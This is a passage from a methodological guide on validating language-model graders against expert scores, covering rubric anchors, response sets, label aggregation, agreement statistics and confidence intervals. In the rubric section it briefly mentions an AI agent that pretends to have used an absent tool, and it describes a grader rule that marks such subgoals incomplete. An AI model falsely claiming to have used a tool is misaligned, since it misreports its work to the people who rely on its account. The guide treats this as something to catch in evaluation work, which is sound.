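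A single expert's score can't show whether experts disagree, and if two experts give a 1 and a 6, one of them may simply have made a mistake. Intermediate cases therefore need at least three experts. At five minutes per case, the 370 cases in the earlier estimate would take three experts about 93 hours in total. To save time, two experts can score every case, with a third added when their scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold or differ by two points or more. The third expert should also score a random sample of the other cases, because two people can agree by chance.

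**Anchors.** An anchor is the written description of a score level. For the support assistant, the full set might be:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reply could do harm, for example by promising a refund the company does not offer |
| 2 | The reply is harmless but misses the problem |
| 3 | The reply identifies the problem, but the customer will have to write again |
| 4 | The reply solves the problem, with flaws the customer can ignore |
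| 5 | The reply solves the problem and needs only small changes of wording |
| 6 | An experienced agent would send the reply unchanged |

The middle anchors are the hardest to write. Experts interpret "fair" and "somewhat helpful" differently, but they can usually tell whether the customer will have to write again. Including two real replies for each level also helps, especially a strong 3 and a weak 4.

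Anchors do not cover every conflict, so the rubric also needs rules for the combinations they miss. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, put such rules into the prompt of a grader that checks whether an AI agent has met each of its subgoals. If a subgoal depends on a tool that is absent, the grader must mark it incomplete, however good the agent's reply is and even if the agent pretends to have used the tool. Experts should get the same rules as the grader.

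Experts should also get the same evidence as the grader. The grader in that study sees only a log of the agent's actions, which may not show whether the database changed. An expert who checked the database might fail an agent that the grader passed, even if both would score the same evidence the same way.

Some evidence suggests that anchors help. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as graders in medicine and compared rates of agreement with experts in 13 of them. Agreement was generally higher for narrow tasks with anchored rubrics than for open-ended ones. It was 0.89 for checking facts in hospital summaries and 0.73 for judging mental-health counselling. But checking a fact is probably easier than judging a counsellor's reply under any rubric, so the anchors may explain only part of the gap.

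Experts should score alone, without seeing the grader's score, one another's scores or the name of the system that wrote the output. Chen and colleagues hid which model had written each summary and shuffled the order. They also let experts abstain when a pair was ambiguous or outside their field, which left 246 of the original 250 pairs. Without that option, an expert who doesn't know the answer may give a 3 to be safe, and that score can't be told apart from a 3 given to an output that belongs in the middle of the scale. Experts should give a reason when they abstain, so that the case can go to another expert if they didn't know the policy, or the rubric can be improved if it didn't cover the case.

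Before the main labelling, all the experts should score the same 20 to 30 cases in a pilot round, with most of the cases likely to be intermediate. The developer then brings the experts together to discuss the cases on which their scores differ most. An expert who misread the reply corrects their score. If people read an anchor differently, the developer rewrites the anchor. If they understand each other and still disagree, the developer keeps their scores unchanged.

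The experts then try the revised rubric on new cases, because agreement on cases they have just discussed is weak evidence that the rubric works. The developer can stop revising when the remaining disagreements don't come from the wording. Pilot cases should stay out of the held-out part, because they shaped the rubric. If a later change to the rubric affects cases that already have labels, the experts have to score those cases again, and the developer has to give the grader the new wording.

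Discussion can produce false agreement, because a junior expert may defer to a senior one without being persuaded. The developer should save the experts' independent scores before any meeting and keep them afterwards.

Even a careful procedure can leave a lot of disagreement. The medical experts in the study by Chen and colleagues had a written guideline with four criteria (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance). All four experts chose the same answer on only 19% of pairs, and at least three did on 54%. Average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets. An expert who has only a list of criteria must still decide how to weigh them when one summary is more fluent and the other more complete.

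### Why forcing one answer can select the wrong grader

The usual way to validate a grader is to have each expert choose one answer, combine those answers into a single label per case, and count how often the grader matches it. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this goes wrong when more than one answer is reasonable. They propose asking each expert for a response set, meaning every answer the expert considers reasonable.

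Suppose raters judge whether a comment is toxic. Of every 100 raters, 20 think only "yes" is reasonable, 50 think only "no" is, and 30 think both are. If the 30 choose at random when they have to pick one answer, the result is 35% "yes" and 65% "no". If raters instead give response sets, marking every answer they find reasonable, 50% accept "yes" and 80% accept "no".

The forced answers don't determine the response sets. A group in which 35 raters accept only "yes" and 65 accept only "no" would also give 35% and 65%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people answer, the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning that the instructions specify which answer to choose when several seem right.

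This matters for choosing a grader because people and language models may choose different answers when they find more than one reasonable. Imagine a set of replies for which the experts find both "pass" and "fail" reasonable but choose "fail" out of caution. Grader P also rates both as reasonable but chooses "pass", while grader Q rates only "fail" as reasonable. Q matches the experts on every forced answer and P on none, but P matches their response sets exactly. A company that wants to send such replies, or pass them to a person, would do better with P, because Q rates them the same as clear failures.

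Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters, using eight commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They ran each grader ten times per item, with prompts for forced answers and for response sets. The graders differed widely in which answer they chose when they would have accepted more than one. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, graders that chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the grader.

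The human data contained only forced answers, so the researchers simulated human response sets, assuming that the ways people resolve doubt fall within the range found among the graders. For each measure of agreement, they then selected the grader that did best on it and checked how well that grader performed two practical tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is.

On toxicity, Mistral Small was the best grader for filtering when evaluated with response sets, but the standard method ranked it seventh of eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the standard method ranked first, was 30% worse than Mistral Small at making the same filtering decisions as people. In the conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, the largest loss is 31%. Choosing the wrong grader could also distort estimates of how common a property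 is. For fluency, selecting the grader by one measure meant using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are bad cases, and some tasks showed no problem. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, the grader that scored best on the usual agreement measure was also the best at the practical job. The models are also old by now. A bigger limitation is that the human response sets were simulated, so the experiments show how badly the standard method can fail if people vary as much as the models do in how they resolve doubt, but not how often that happens with real experts.

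Guerdan and colleagues recommend removing the indeterminacy wherever possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that is impossible, developers should collect response sets and compare the share of raters who accept each answer with the share of the grader's runs that accept it. In the toxicity example, the experts' shares are 0.5 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no". A grader whose shares are 0.6 and 0.8 has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, and one whose shares are 0.2 and 0.8 has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09, so the developer should prefer the first.

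A developer who already has forced answers does not have to start again. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to estimate how raters turn response sets into forced choices. Graders selected with this estimate did almost as well as those selected with complete response sets. If only forced answers are available, the researchers advise comparing the whole distribution of human answers with the grader's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the human distribution first:

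D = Σ *h* log(*h*/*g*),

where *h* is the share of people who chose an answer, *g* is the grader's share, and the sum runs over all the answers. This heavily penalises a grader that almost never gives an answer many people chose. It worked nearly as well as response sets until roughly 20% to 30% of people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.

Giving a response set takes experts more work than giving a single score, and on a 1-to-6 scale the extra work is considerable. Response sets are most useful for intermediate cases, where the developer can ask experts to list every score they would accept. Asking only for the lowest and highest acceptable scores would be quicker, but an expert who accepts only 2 and 5 would then seem to accept 3 and 4 as well. The method also needs a scale with separate levels, so it does not directly apply to continuous scores such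 as percentages.

A company that has to pass or block every reply may reasonably object that a response set of "pass or fail" doesn't show which way its experts lean. If the company wants to adopt their default, it should write that default into the rubric, for example "if in doubt, fail", so that every expert and the grader follow the same rule. The task is then fully specified, and forced answers are enough.

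### Combining several experts' scores

Most measures of a grader's error need one expert score per case, so the developer has to combine the individual scores. Three ways of doing so give these results:

| Expert scores | Mean | Median | Majority at a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tied |
| 1, 1, 6, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tied |
| 1, 4, 4, 4 | 3.25 | 4 | Pass |

The **mean** uses every score and suits a company that wants to estimate average quality. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and a single extreme score can move it across the threshold. The **median** is less sensitive to extreme scores, which helps if the expert who gave the 1 was careless but is dangerous if that expert was the only one who noticed a false promise of a refund.

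A majority vote suits pass/fail decisions, but a reply that three of five experts passed gets the same label as one that all five passed. It also needs a rule for ties. In the study by Chen and colleagues, four experts sometimes split evenly between two summaries. Majority voting recorded these cases as ties, although none of the four had chosen a tie.

An **adjudicated** label comes from a discussion among the experts or from a senior expert who settles the disagreement. Adjudication works well for questions of fact. To label factually wrong statements in summaries, Chen and colleagues had four annotators review the summaries together and resolve their differences by discussion. Adjudication works less well when experts hold opposing views about what good service is, because the label may reflect only whose opinion prevailed. The adjudicator should not see the grader's score.

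Keeping the **full distribution** preserves the difference between scores of 3, 4, 3, 4 and scores of 1, 1, 6, 6. It needs more experts per case, since with only three, the share of experts giving each answer can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the experts had to choose one answer each, the distribution doesn't show which other answers they would have accepted.

The developer should save each expert's score, however they resolve the disagreement, because individual scores can't be recovered from a mean. For replies that are partly right, the mean is a sensible expert score. Disagreements involving factual errors need adjudication. When experts hold opposing views, someone with authority over the policy should decide between them. Until then, the developer should report those cases separately instead of comparing the grader with a mean, such as 3.5, that no expert intended. Label errors also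 affect later calculations, including the slope used to detect score compression.

### How the choice of label changes the reported agreement

The choice of label can change a grader's measured agreement with experts, even when the grader's answers stay the same. The healthcare review cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4, acting as the grader, agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

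Matching at least one expert is an easy test, and it gets easier as more experts are added. With three possible answers, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of matching when all four experts agree, a two-in-three chance when they give two different answers, and is certain to match when they give all three. Given how often the experts agreed, random guessing would have matched at least one of them on roughly 60% to 76% of pairs, so 83% is only modestly better than chance.

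The majority figure also has a problem, because a grader that always answered "tie" would have scored nearly as well as GPT-4. The experts' majority label was a tie for 48.5% of pairs, averaged over the five datasets. Some of these ties were split votes. In 12 of the 246 pairs, the experts divided two against two and GPT-4 declared a tie, which matches the majority label but counted as a failure under the test of matching at least one expert.

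GPT-4 may have been as good as a person at this task. On average, each expert agreed with the majority of the other three 45% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4. But the result still means that a figure such as 0.83 can't be interpreted without knowing the reference label. Across the 13 studies in the review, agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, and differences in the reference label may account for some of that range.

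### Labels of "ambiguous"

Some labelling schemes let people mark a case as ambiguous. The developer then has to decide how to count those cases, which can change the result substantially. In their study of agents, Chong and colleagues report "high agreement" between a human rater and their grader. How much we can learn about difficult cases from such a finding depends on how the ambiguous ones are handled.

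The most generous rule counts every ambiguous label as agreement, whatever the grader answered. If a share *a* of the labels is ambiguous and the grader agrees with people on a share *p* of the rest, the reported figure becomes

*p* + *a*(1 − *p*).

If a grader agrees with people on 60% of the cases with a clear label, a rule that counts every ambiguous case as agreement raises its overall agreement to 64% when 10% of cases are ambiguous. When half are ambiguous, which is more likely in a set of intermediate cases, agreement rises to 80%. The rule therefore raises agreement most where the grader needs the closest check, and it raises a poor grader's score more than a good one's.

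The rule is defensible because a grader makes no mistake by choosing either "pass" or "fail" when both are reasonable. But it gives the same credit to a grader that passes all the ambiguous replies, one that fails them all and one that picks at random, although a company would send very different replies to its customers depending on which one it used.

Leaving out the ambiguous cases gives 60%, which is accurate for the clear cases but doesn't cover the ambiguous ones. The best solution is to let the grader answer "ambiguous" too, under the same written rule as the experts, and to count that answer as a match only when the grader and the experts both give it. If the labels already exist and the grader couldn't answer "ambiguous", the developer can report the number of ambiguous cases, the agreement on the rest, and how often the grader passed the ambiguous ones.

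## Measuring the grader's error against expert scores

Once the experts and the grader have both scored the held-out cases, the developer has to quantify how far apart their scores are. A review of graders in medicine by Li and colleagues lists nine commonly used measures, each suited to a different question.

In the formulas below, *e* is a case's expert score, *g* is the grader's score and *n* is the number of cases. If the developer drew extra cases from some strata, every average needs the weights described earlier.

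### Two graders compared by hand

Suppose experts have scored ten replies on the 1-to-6 scale, two at each level from 1 to 5. Two new graders, again called A and B, score the same replies.

| Expert score (two replies each) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Grader B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Exact agreement is the share of replies that the grader and the expert score identically. It is 0% for A and 60% for B. Within-one agreement also counts scores one level apart, and both graders reach 100%.

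Bias and mean absolute error (MAE) measure distance:

bias = Σ(*g* − *e*)/*n*

MAE = Σ|*g* − *e*|/*n*

A's bias is +1 and its MAE is 1.0. B scores two replies one point too high and two others one point too low, so its bias is 0 and its MAE is 4/10 = 0.4. Dividing the MAE by the length of the scale, here 5, gives the normalised MAE, which allows comparisons between tests with different scales. Dev and colleagues report their results in this form.

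Cohen's kappa asks how much better exact agreement is than chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the grader handed out its scores at random. The experts give each level from 1 to 5 to 20% of replies. B gives a 2 to 40%, a 3 to 20% and a 4 to 40%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.20, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

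Plain kappa treats a grader that is one level off as harshly as one that is four levels off. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) weights each disagreement by the square of its size. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the usual formula, with weights of (*i* − *j*)²/(*N* − 1)² for scores *i* and *j* on a scale of *N* levels. The denominator of the weights cancels, which leaves

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference)/(average squared difference if the scores were paired at random).

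The second average equals the variance of the expert scores, plus the variance of the grader's scores, plus the square of the bias. For A, every difference is 1, and random pairing would give 2 + 2 + 1² = 5, so QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. For B, the average squared difference is 0.4, and random pairing would give 2 + 0.8 + 0² = 2.8, so QWK is 1 − 0.4/2.8 ≈ 0.86.

Correlations ignore where on the scale the grader puts its scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

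*r* = Σ(*e* − *ē*)(*g* − *ḡ*)/√(Σ(*e* − *ē*)² Σ(*g* − *ḡ*)²),

where *ē* and *ḡ* are the average scores. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. Kendall correlation counts pairs of replies instead. It subtracts the pairs that the grader puts in the wrong order from those it puts in the right order, then divides by √(*T*ₑ*T*_g), where *T*ₑ is the number of pairs to which the experts gave different scores and *T*_g is the same number for the grader. B orders 32 pairs correctly and none wrongly, but the experts separated 40 pairs, so its Kendall correlation is 32/√(40 × 32) = 0.89.

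The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between replies. The absolute-agreement form includes differences in severity between raters in the total, so A gets 0.82. The consistency form leaves them out, so A gets 1. If a study doesn't report which form it used, readers can't tell whether leniency would have lowered a grader's ICC.

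For pass/fail decisions at a threshold, sensitivity is the share of expert-passed replies that the grader also passes. Specificity is the share of expert-failed replies that the grader also fails.

The last column below adds a third grader, which gives every reply a 3 without reading it.

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | How often do the scores match? | 0% | 60% | 20% |
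| Within-one agreement | How often are they at most one level apart? | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Bias | Is the grader lenient or severe on average? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| MAE | How far off is its average score for a reply? | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Normalised MAE | How large is that as a share of the scale? | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Cohen's kappa | How much do exact matches exceed chance? | −0.19 | 0.50 | 0 |
| QWK | The same, if large errors count much more? | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0 |
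| Pearson | Do the scores follow a straight line? | 1 | 0.95 | Undefined |
| Spearman | Do the ranks match? | 1 | 0.95 | Undefined |
| Kendall | How many pairs are in the right order? | 1 | 0.89 | Undefined |
| ICC, absolute agreement | How much variation comes from the replies? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Sensitivity / specificity at 4 | Are the decisions right at this threshold? | 100% / 67% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
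| Sensitivity / specificity at 5 | Are they right at a higher one? | 100% / 75% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

B looks better than A on most of these measures, and with a threshold of 4 it makes no mistakes. But it never gives a 1 or a 5. On the support scale described earlier, a 1 is a reply that could do harm and a 2 is a harmless reply that misses the problem. B gives both a 2, so adjusting its scores later can't separate them. If the company raised its threshold to 5, B would block every reply.

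Subtracting one from each of A's scores makes them match the experts' scores exactly. This correction would fail for any reply the experts gave a 6, because A cannot give a 7, but this example has no such replies. Exact agreement and kappa make A look worse than the grader that reads nothing, although A's scores contain everything the company needs.

### Choosing a measure for each use

The earlier sections described four uses of a grader's scores. Each calls for a different measure.

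| Use | Main measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking replies or systems | Spearman or Kendall | Severity |
| Passing or blocking each reply | Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold | Errors that don't cross the threshold |
| Estimating a mean score or pass rate | Bias, or the grader's pass rate minus the experts' | Errors on single replies that cancel out |
| Measuring the difference between two systems | Bias for each system separately | Errors on single replies that cancel out |

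To check a grader's ranking of systems, the developer should correlate the grader's and experts' average scores for each system, not their scores for single replies. The error in the difference between two systems is the grader's bias on one minus its bias on the other. If the bias is +0.2 on one system and −0.3 on the other, the measured difference is off by 0.5.

MAE, QWK and the ICC don't exactly match any of the four uses. They are most helpful when comparing two versions of a grader on the same cases, or when people will read the individual scores.

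Bias and MAE are more informative together. The MAE is never smaller than the absolute value of the bias, and when the two are close, nearly all the errors run in one direction. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small language models from 2024 score 300 short answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B had an MAE of 27.7 and a bias of +23.0, so most of its error was leniency. Qwen2.5 7B had an MAE of 18.6 and a bias of only +9.5.

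Correcting Llama's leniency would not have made it a good grader, because its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.28 with the average human score. Yet when it scored each answer three times, it gave the same score every time for 97.3% of answers. Getting the same score on repeated runs therefore doesn't show that a grader is accurate.

### When most of the scores are the same

Exact agreement is easy when the experts give nearly everything the same score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5. The median expert score for fluency was 5 on 86% of them. A program that always answered 5 would match that median 86% of the time but find none of the badly written summaries.

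The real graders did far worse on this measure. Gemma 3 matched the experts on 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%, mostly because they gave lower scores than the experts did. The rubric may partly explain this, because it required graders to penalise formatting problems and the summaries were all in lower case. Both graders' scores still followed the experts' ranking to some extent, with Kendall correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. The program that always answers 5 can't separate better summaries from worse ones, even though its exact agreement is several times higher.

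The constant grader gets a kappa of 0, as it should, but kappa can also make good agreement look poor. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots support people in crisis, clinicians gave the same verdict on 92.8% of the criteria about disclaimers, yet their kappa was only 0.27. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 90%. That left only ten points for improvement over chance, so each disagreement lowered kappa sharply. Someone who looked only at kappa would think disclaimers were too vague to grade, even though the clinicians agreed on them more often than on anything else.

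QWK can even be negative when raters agree on most cases. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports that ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point, but QWK was −0.11. A simple example with 28 cases gives the same figures. Two raters use only the top score and the one below it. Both give the top score to 22 cases, only the first gives the lower score to two of the others, and only the second gives it to the remaining four. They agree on 22/28 = 78.6% of cases, but if each assigned the same number of each score at random, their expected agreement would be 80.6%, so QWK is (0.786 − 0.806)/(1 − 0.806), or about −0.11. Changing two or three ratings would change the result greatly.

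One proposed remedy is Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports both kappa and AC1 for a question that annotators answered "yes" only 11.8% of the time. Agreement between annotators was 0.41 by kappa and 0.85 by AC1. However, AC1 brings back the original problem, because a grader that answered "no" every time would agree with an annotator on 88.2% of those cases and get an AC1 of about 0.87, slightly higher than the annotators' 0.85.

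Because no single number is enough, the developer should report exact agreement and kappa together, with a table showing how many cases received each combination of expert and grader score. Readers can calculate every other measure from that table, except those that need unrounded scores. Sensitivity and specificity also help. If a pass requires a 5, the program that always answers 5 has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

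QWK also depends on the spread of scores. Grader A, which always adds one point, has a QWK of 0.80 on the ten replies above. If the experts had given half the replies a 3 and the other half a 4, the same grader would have a QWK of 0.33. A developer therefore can't compare a QWK from borderline cases with one from the whole scale. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), which uses QWK to evaluate essay scoring, mentions this sensitivity and also notes that the squared penalty may not fit what the levels mean. QWK counts a three-level error nine times as heavily as a one-level error, even if the one-level error puts a harmful reply in front of a customer.

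### How much credit to give for near misses

Within-one agreement looks good for nearly any grader that avoids the ends of the scale. On a 1-to-6 scale, a grader that always gives a 3 is within one level whenever the experts give a 2, 3 or 4.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* shows how much measures of agreement can differ on the same 135 answers. Its grader used a five-level scale from 0 to 1 to score how much of a hidden formula an AI system had recovered. The score matched that of five experts exactly on 66.7% of answers and was within one level on 98.5%. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.84, compared with 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts. The paper argues that exact agreement understates the grader's quality because it counts small and large errors the same.

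That is fair if readers only want a system's average score. But the top level means the system recovered the whole formula, while the level below means it recovered the published part and most of the added terms. The grader gave the wrong level on 45 answers, 43 of them by a single step. To know how often a system recovers the complete formula, a reader would need to know how many of those 43 errors were between the top two levels. The 98.5% is also less remarkable than it seems. The grader hardly ever used the bottom level, and if the experts' scores were spread evenly over the other four, a grader that always gave 0.5 would be within one level 75% of the time.

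*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports within-one agreement alongside QWK because its scores bunched around the average, which makes QWK's correction for chance unreliable. Bunching also makes within-one agreement easier to achieve, so the result needs to be compared with what a constant score would achieve. The same comparison is useful for MAE. In the ten-reply example, A's MAE of 1.0 is only slightly better than the 1.2 from always answering 3.

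### Whether rank correlation is enough

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, argue for using Spearman rank correlation as the only measure of performance, as they did when six open-weight models scored 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The models' scores were higher than the reviewers' and much less spread out. In one funding round, the reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 4.70 and 0.29 for Gemma 3 27B, the best model. MAE would largely reflect this mismatch, which a funder could remove by shifting and stretching the models' scores. The funders also use the final panel scores only to rank applications.

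Rank correlation suits a funder that pays for applications from the top of the list until the money runs out, because only the order matters. For a company that blocks every reply scored below 4, the grader's severity matters too. The company can first rescale the scores using some of its expert labels, but it then has to check how accurate the rescaled scores are. Rank correlation can't measure that, because shifting and stretching the scores leaves their ranks unchanged.

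Rescaling also does little for a weak grader. Gemma's average Spearman correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26. Suppose the ordinary correlation is the same and the expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.82. If the funder stretches the grader's scores until their mean and spread match the experts', the typical error (the root mean square) is

0.82 × √(2 × (1 − 0.26)) ≈ 1.0 point.

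Giving every application the average score would produce an error of 0.82. The linear rule with the smallest error makes the grader's scores almost all the same and reduces the error only to 0.79.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) took the opposite position and reported both kinds of measure throughout. They used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to mark physics work, and averaged the marks to get a committee mark. Their results show how each kind of measure can mislead.

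The models graded answers to 1,151 short questions using either the correct solution or a deliberately corrupted one, for example with a flipped sign. The committee's average error rose from 8% of the available marks with the correct solution to 32% with the corrupted one, because the models marked down right answers that didn't match it. The Spearman correlation fell only from 0.89 to 0.77, so a developer who looked at the correlation alone might well have considered the grader usable even with corrupted solutions.

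The essays had the reverse problem. Adding marking guidance and five marked sample scripts cut the committee's MAE from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, well below the 6.8 marks by which two human markers differed on average. Yet the committee's Spearman correlation with the average human mark was 0.03. The examples moved the models' marks close to the usual human mark, which is enough for a low MAE when most essays get similar marks.

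The models may not be the only source of the disagreement, because the human markers hardly agreed with each other on the order of the essays either. The average correlation between two markers was 0.05, and the ICC for a single marker was 0.035. At that level, the average of five markers' scores has a reliability of only about 0.15, so even a grader that measured every essay's true quality perfectly would be expected to correlate with that average at no more than about 0.4.

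Developers should therefore report both how well the grader's scores follow the order of people's scores and how far apart the two sets of scores are. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first checks a grader's Pearson correlation with people, then compares its kappa with the range found among people.

### Comparing the grader with one expert or with an average

An average of several experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's score. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a reliability of 0.57 for a single annotator's grade, using Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It reports 0.80 for the panel's average, using an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). A grader's measured error therefore tends to be lower against an average than against one expert's score, which can make the grader look better than a human expert when it isn't.

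*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how graders' correlation with human ratings changes when the ratings are averaged, using answers in Indian languages that three people had rated. On how well the answer met the task's requirements, five graders had an average correlation of 0.42 with single raters and 0.52 with the average of all three. The raters' correlation with one another was 0.47. The graders did slightly worse than people on the like-for-like comparison, 0.42 against 0.47, because both figures are correlations with single raters. Comparing 0.52 with 0.47 would wrongly suggest that they did better.

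The same mistake is easy to make with the grant study. Thelwall and colleagues report that Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, which is higher than the reviewers' correlation of 0.24 with one another, but only 0.19 with individual reviewers.

To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues set one rater aside and compared both that rater and the grader with the average of the other two. A developer can repeat this for each rater in turn and average the results.

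### Putting an interval around the result

Every measure in this section is an estimate from a limited number of cases. The formula given earlier for an agreement rate doesn't apply to QWK or correlations, but the bootstrap works for nearly all the measures here. The developer draws *n* cases at random from the *n* held-out cases, putting each one back after drawing it, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. After recalculating the measure on the new set, the developer repeats the process several thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

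With 5,000 repetitions, Tiwari obtained these intervals:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.49) |
| MAE | 27.7 (25.7 to 29.9) | 18.6 (17.0 to 20.5) |

Qwen's scores were clearly closer to people's, but it is uncertain whether they also correlated more strongly with people's scores, since the intervals for the correlation overlap almost completely.

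One grader may be better than another even if their intervals overlap. Both graders scored the same answers, so an unusually hard set would affect both. It is better to calculate the difference between the graders on each resampled set and form an interval for that difference. If that interval excludes zero, there is good evidence that one grader is better. Haldar and colleagues resampled in this way 10,000 times to compare methods of predicting the expert scores.

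The bootstrap has to resample related cases as a group. Tiwari's data had three answers to each of 100 questions, but the bootstrap drew the 300 answers one at a time. If a grader misinterprets a question, it may misjudge all three answers, and the intervals will be too narrow. In the study of scientific laws, 135 submissions had several rubric items each, 892 in total, and the researchers drew whole submissions instead of single items. If the developer used stratified sampling, the bootstrap should draw from each stratum separately and apply the weights to each resample.

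The bootstrap also fails when a small sample contains no errors. If a grader agrees with the experts on 20 cases out of 20, every resampled set will have 100% agreement, and the interval will run from 100% to 100%. An exact calculation shows that the true rate could be as low as 83%. Resampling cases doesn't account for uncertainty about the experts either. Three other experts might have given different scores, and the developer can only learn how different by asking more experts.

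### Reporting by criterion and by task

A grader can agree well with experts overall and still do poorly on one criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models check chatbots' replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Kappa with the human consensus averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across individual models and criteria. A company that mainly cares about one criterion therefore needs the kappa for that criterion.

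Differences between tasks can be larger still. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the models' Spearman correlations with human markers were above 0.83 for scientific plots, above 0.6 for exam questions and near zero for essays. An average of the three would seem acceptable but would not describe how well the models agreed with human markers on any one task.

Some measures are not comparable between tasks. Norman and colleagues calculated both exact agreement and kappa on their three benchmarks. Averaged over the graders, exact agreement was higher than kappa by 39 points on one benchmark, 24 on another and 10 on the third. An agreement rate of 85% may therefore be much harder to achieve on one task than on another.

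Splitting the results leaves fewer cases in each part, so every figure needs its own confidence interval. With many criteria, the highest and lowest figures will also be partly due to luck. A developer who finds that the grader does badly on one criterion out of twenty should label more cases for that criterion before rewriting the grader.

### What a regression model adds

Agreement measures show how much the grader and the experts disagree, but not why. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared Pearson correlation, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha across several graders and found that they showed broadly similar patterns and gave little insight into the source of the disagreement. A grader might be severe on everything, favour one company's models or reward long replies, and any of these faults would lower the same agreement score.

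The UK AI Security Institute's framework, which Dubois and colleagues set out in *Skewed Score*, separates these causes with a regression. It assumes that behind each whole-number score is a position on a continuous scale of quality, and that a series of cutpoints divides this scale into the levels. For a score on a scale of several levels,

logit P(score ≤ *j*) = *c*ⱼ − φ,

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system + …

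Here *c*ⱼ is the cutpoint between level *j* and the next one, φ is the position on the hidden scale, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. "Grader" is +1 when the score comes from the model and −1 when it comes from the human, so the gap between them is 2β₁. "System" is coded the same way for the two AI systems under test. The developer can add terms for the question, the length of the reply, or particular combinations of grader and system. For example, if a grader favours models from its own family, the term for that combination will be positive.

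The effects are in log-odds, which are easier to interpret as probabilities. Suppose 2β₁ is −1, meaning the grader is severe. A reply with a 50% chance of getting at least a 4 from the expert then has only a 27% chance of getting at least a 4 from the grader. A reply with a 90% chance from the expert has a 77% chance from the grader. The same severity therefore changes more decisions about borderline replies than about good ones.

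The framework is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a credible interval, a range that contains the effect with a stated probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. A developer can use these intervals to conclude that a grader is close enough to the experts, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. The developer chooses a range of effects too small to matter and checks whether the whole credible interval lies inside it. Dubois and colleagues mention a conventional range of −0.18 to 0.18. Effects in that range would move a 50% chance of passing to between 46% and 54%. A company that blocks millions of replies may need a narrower range.

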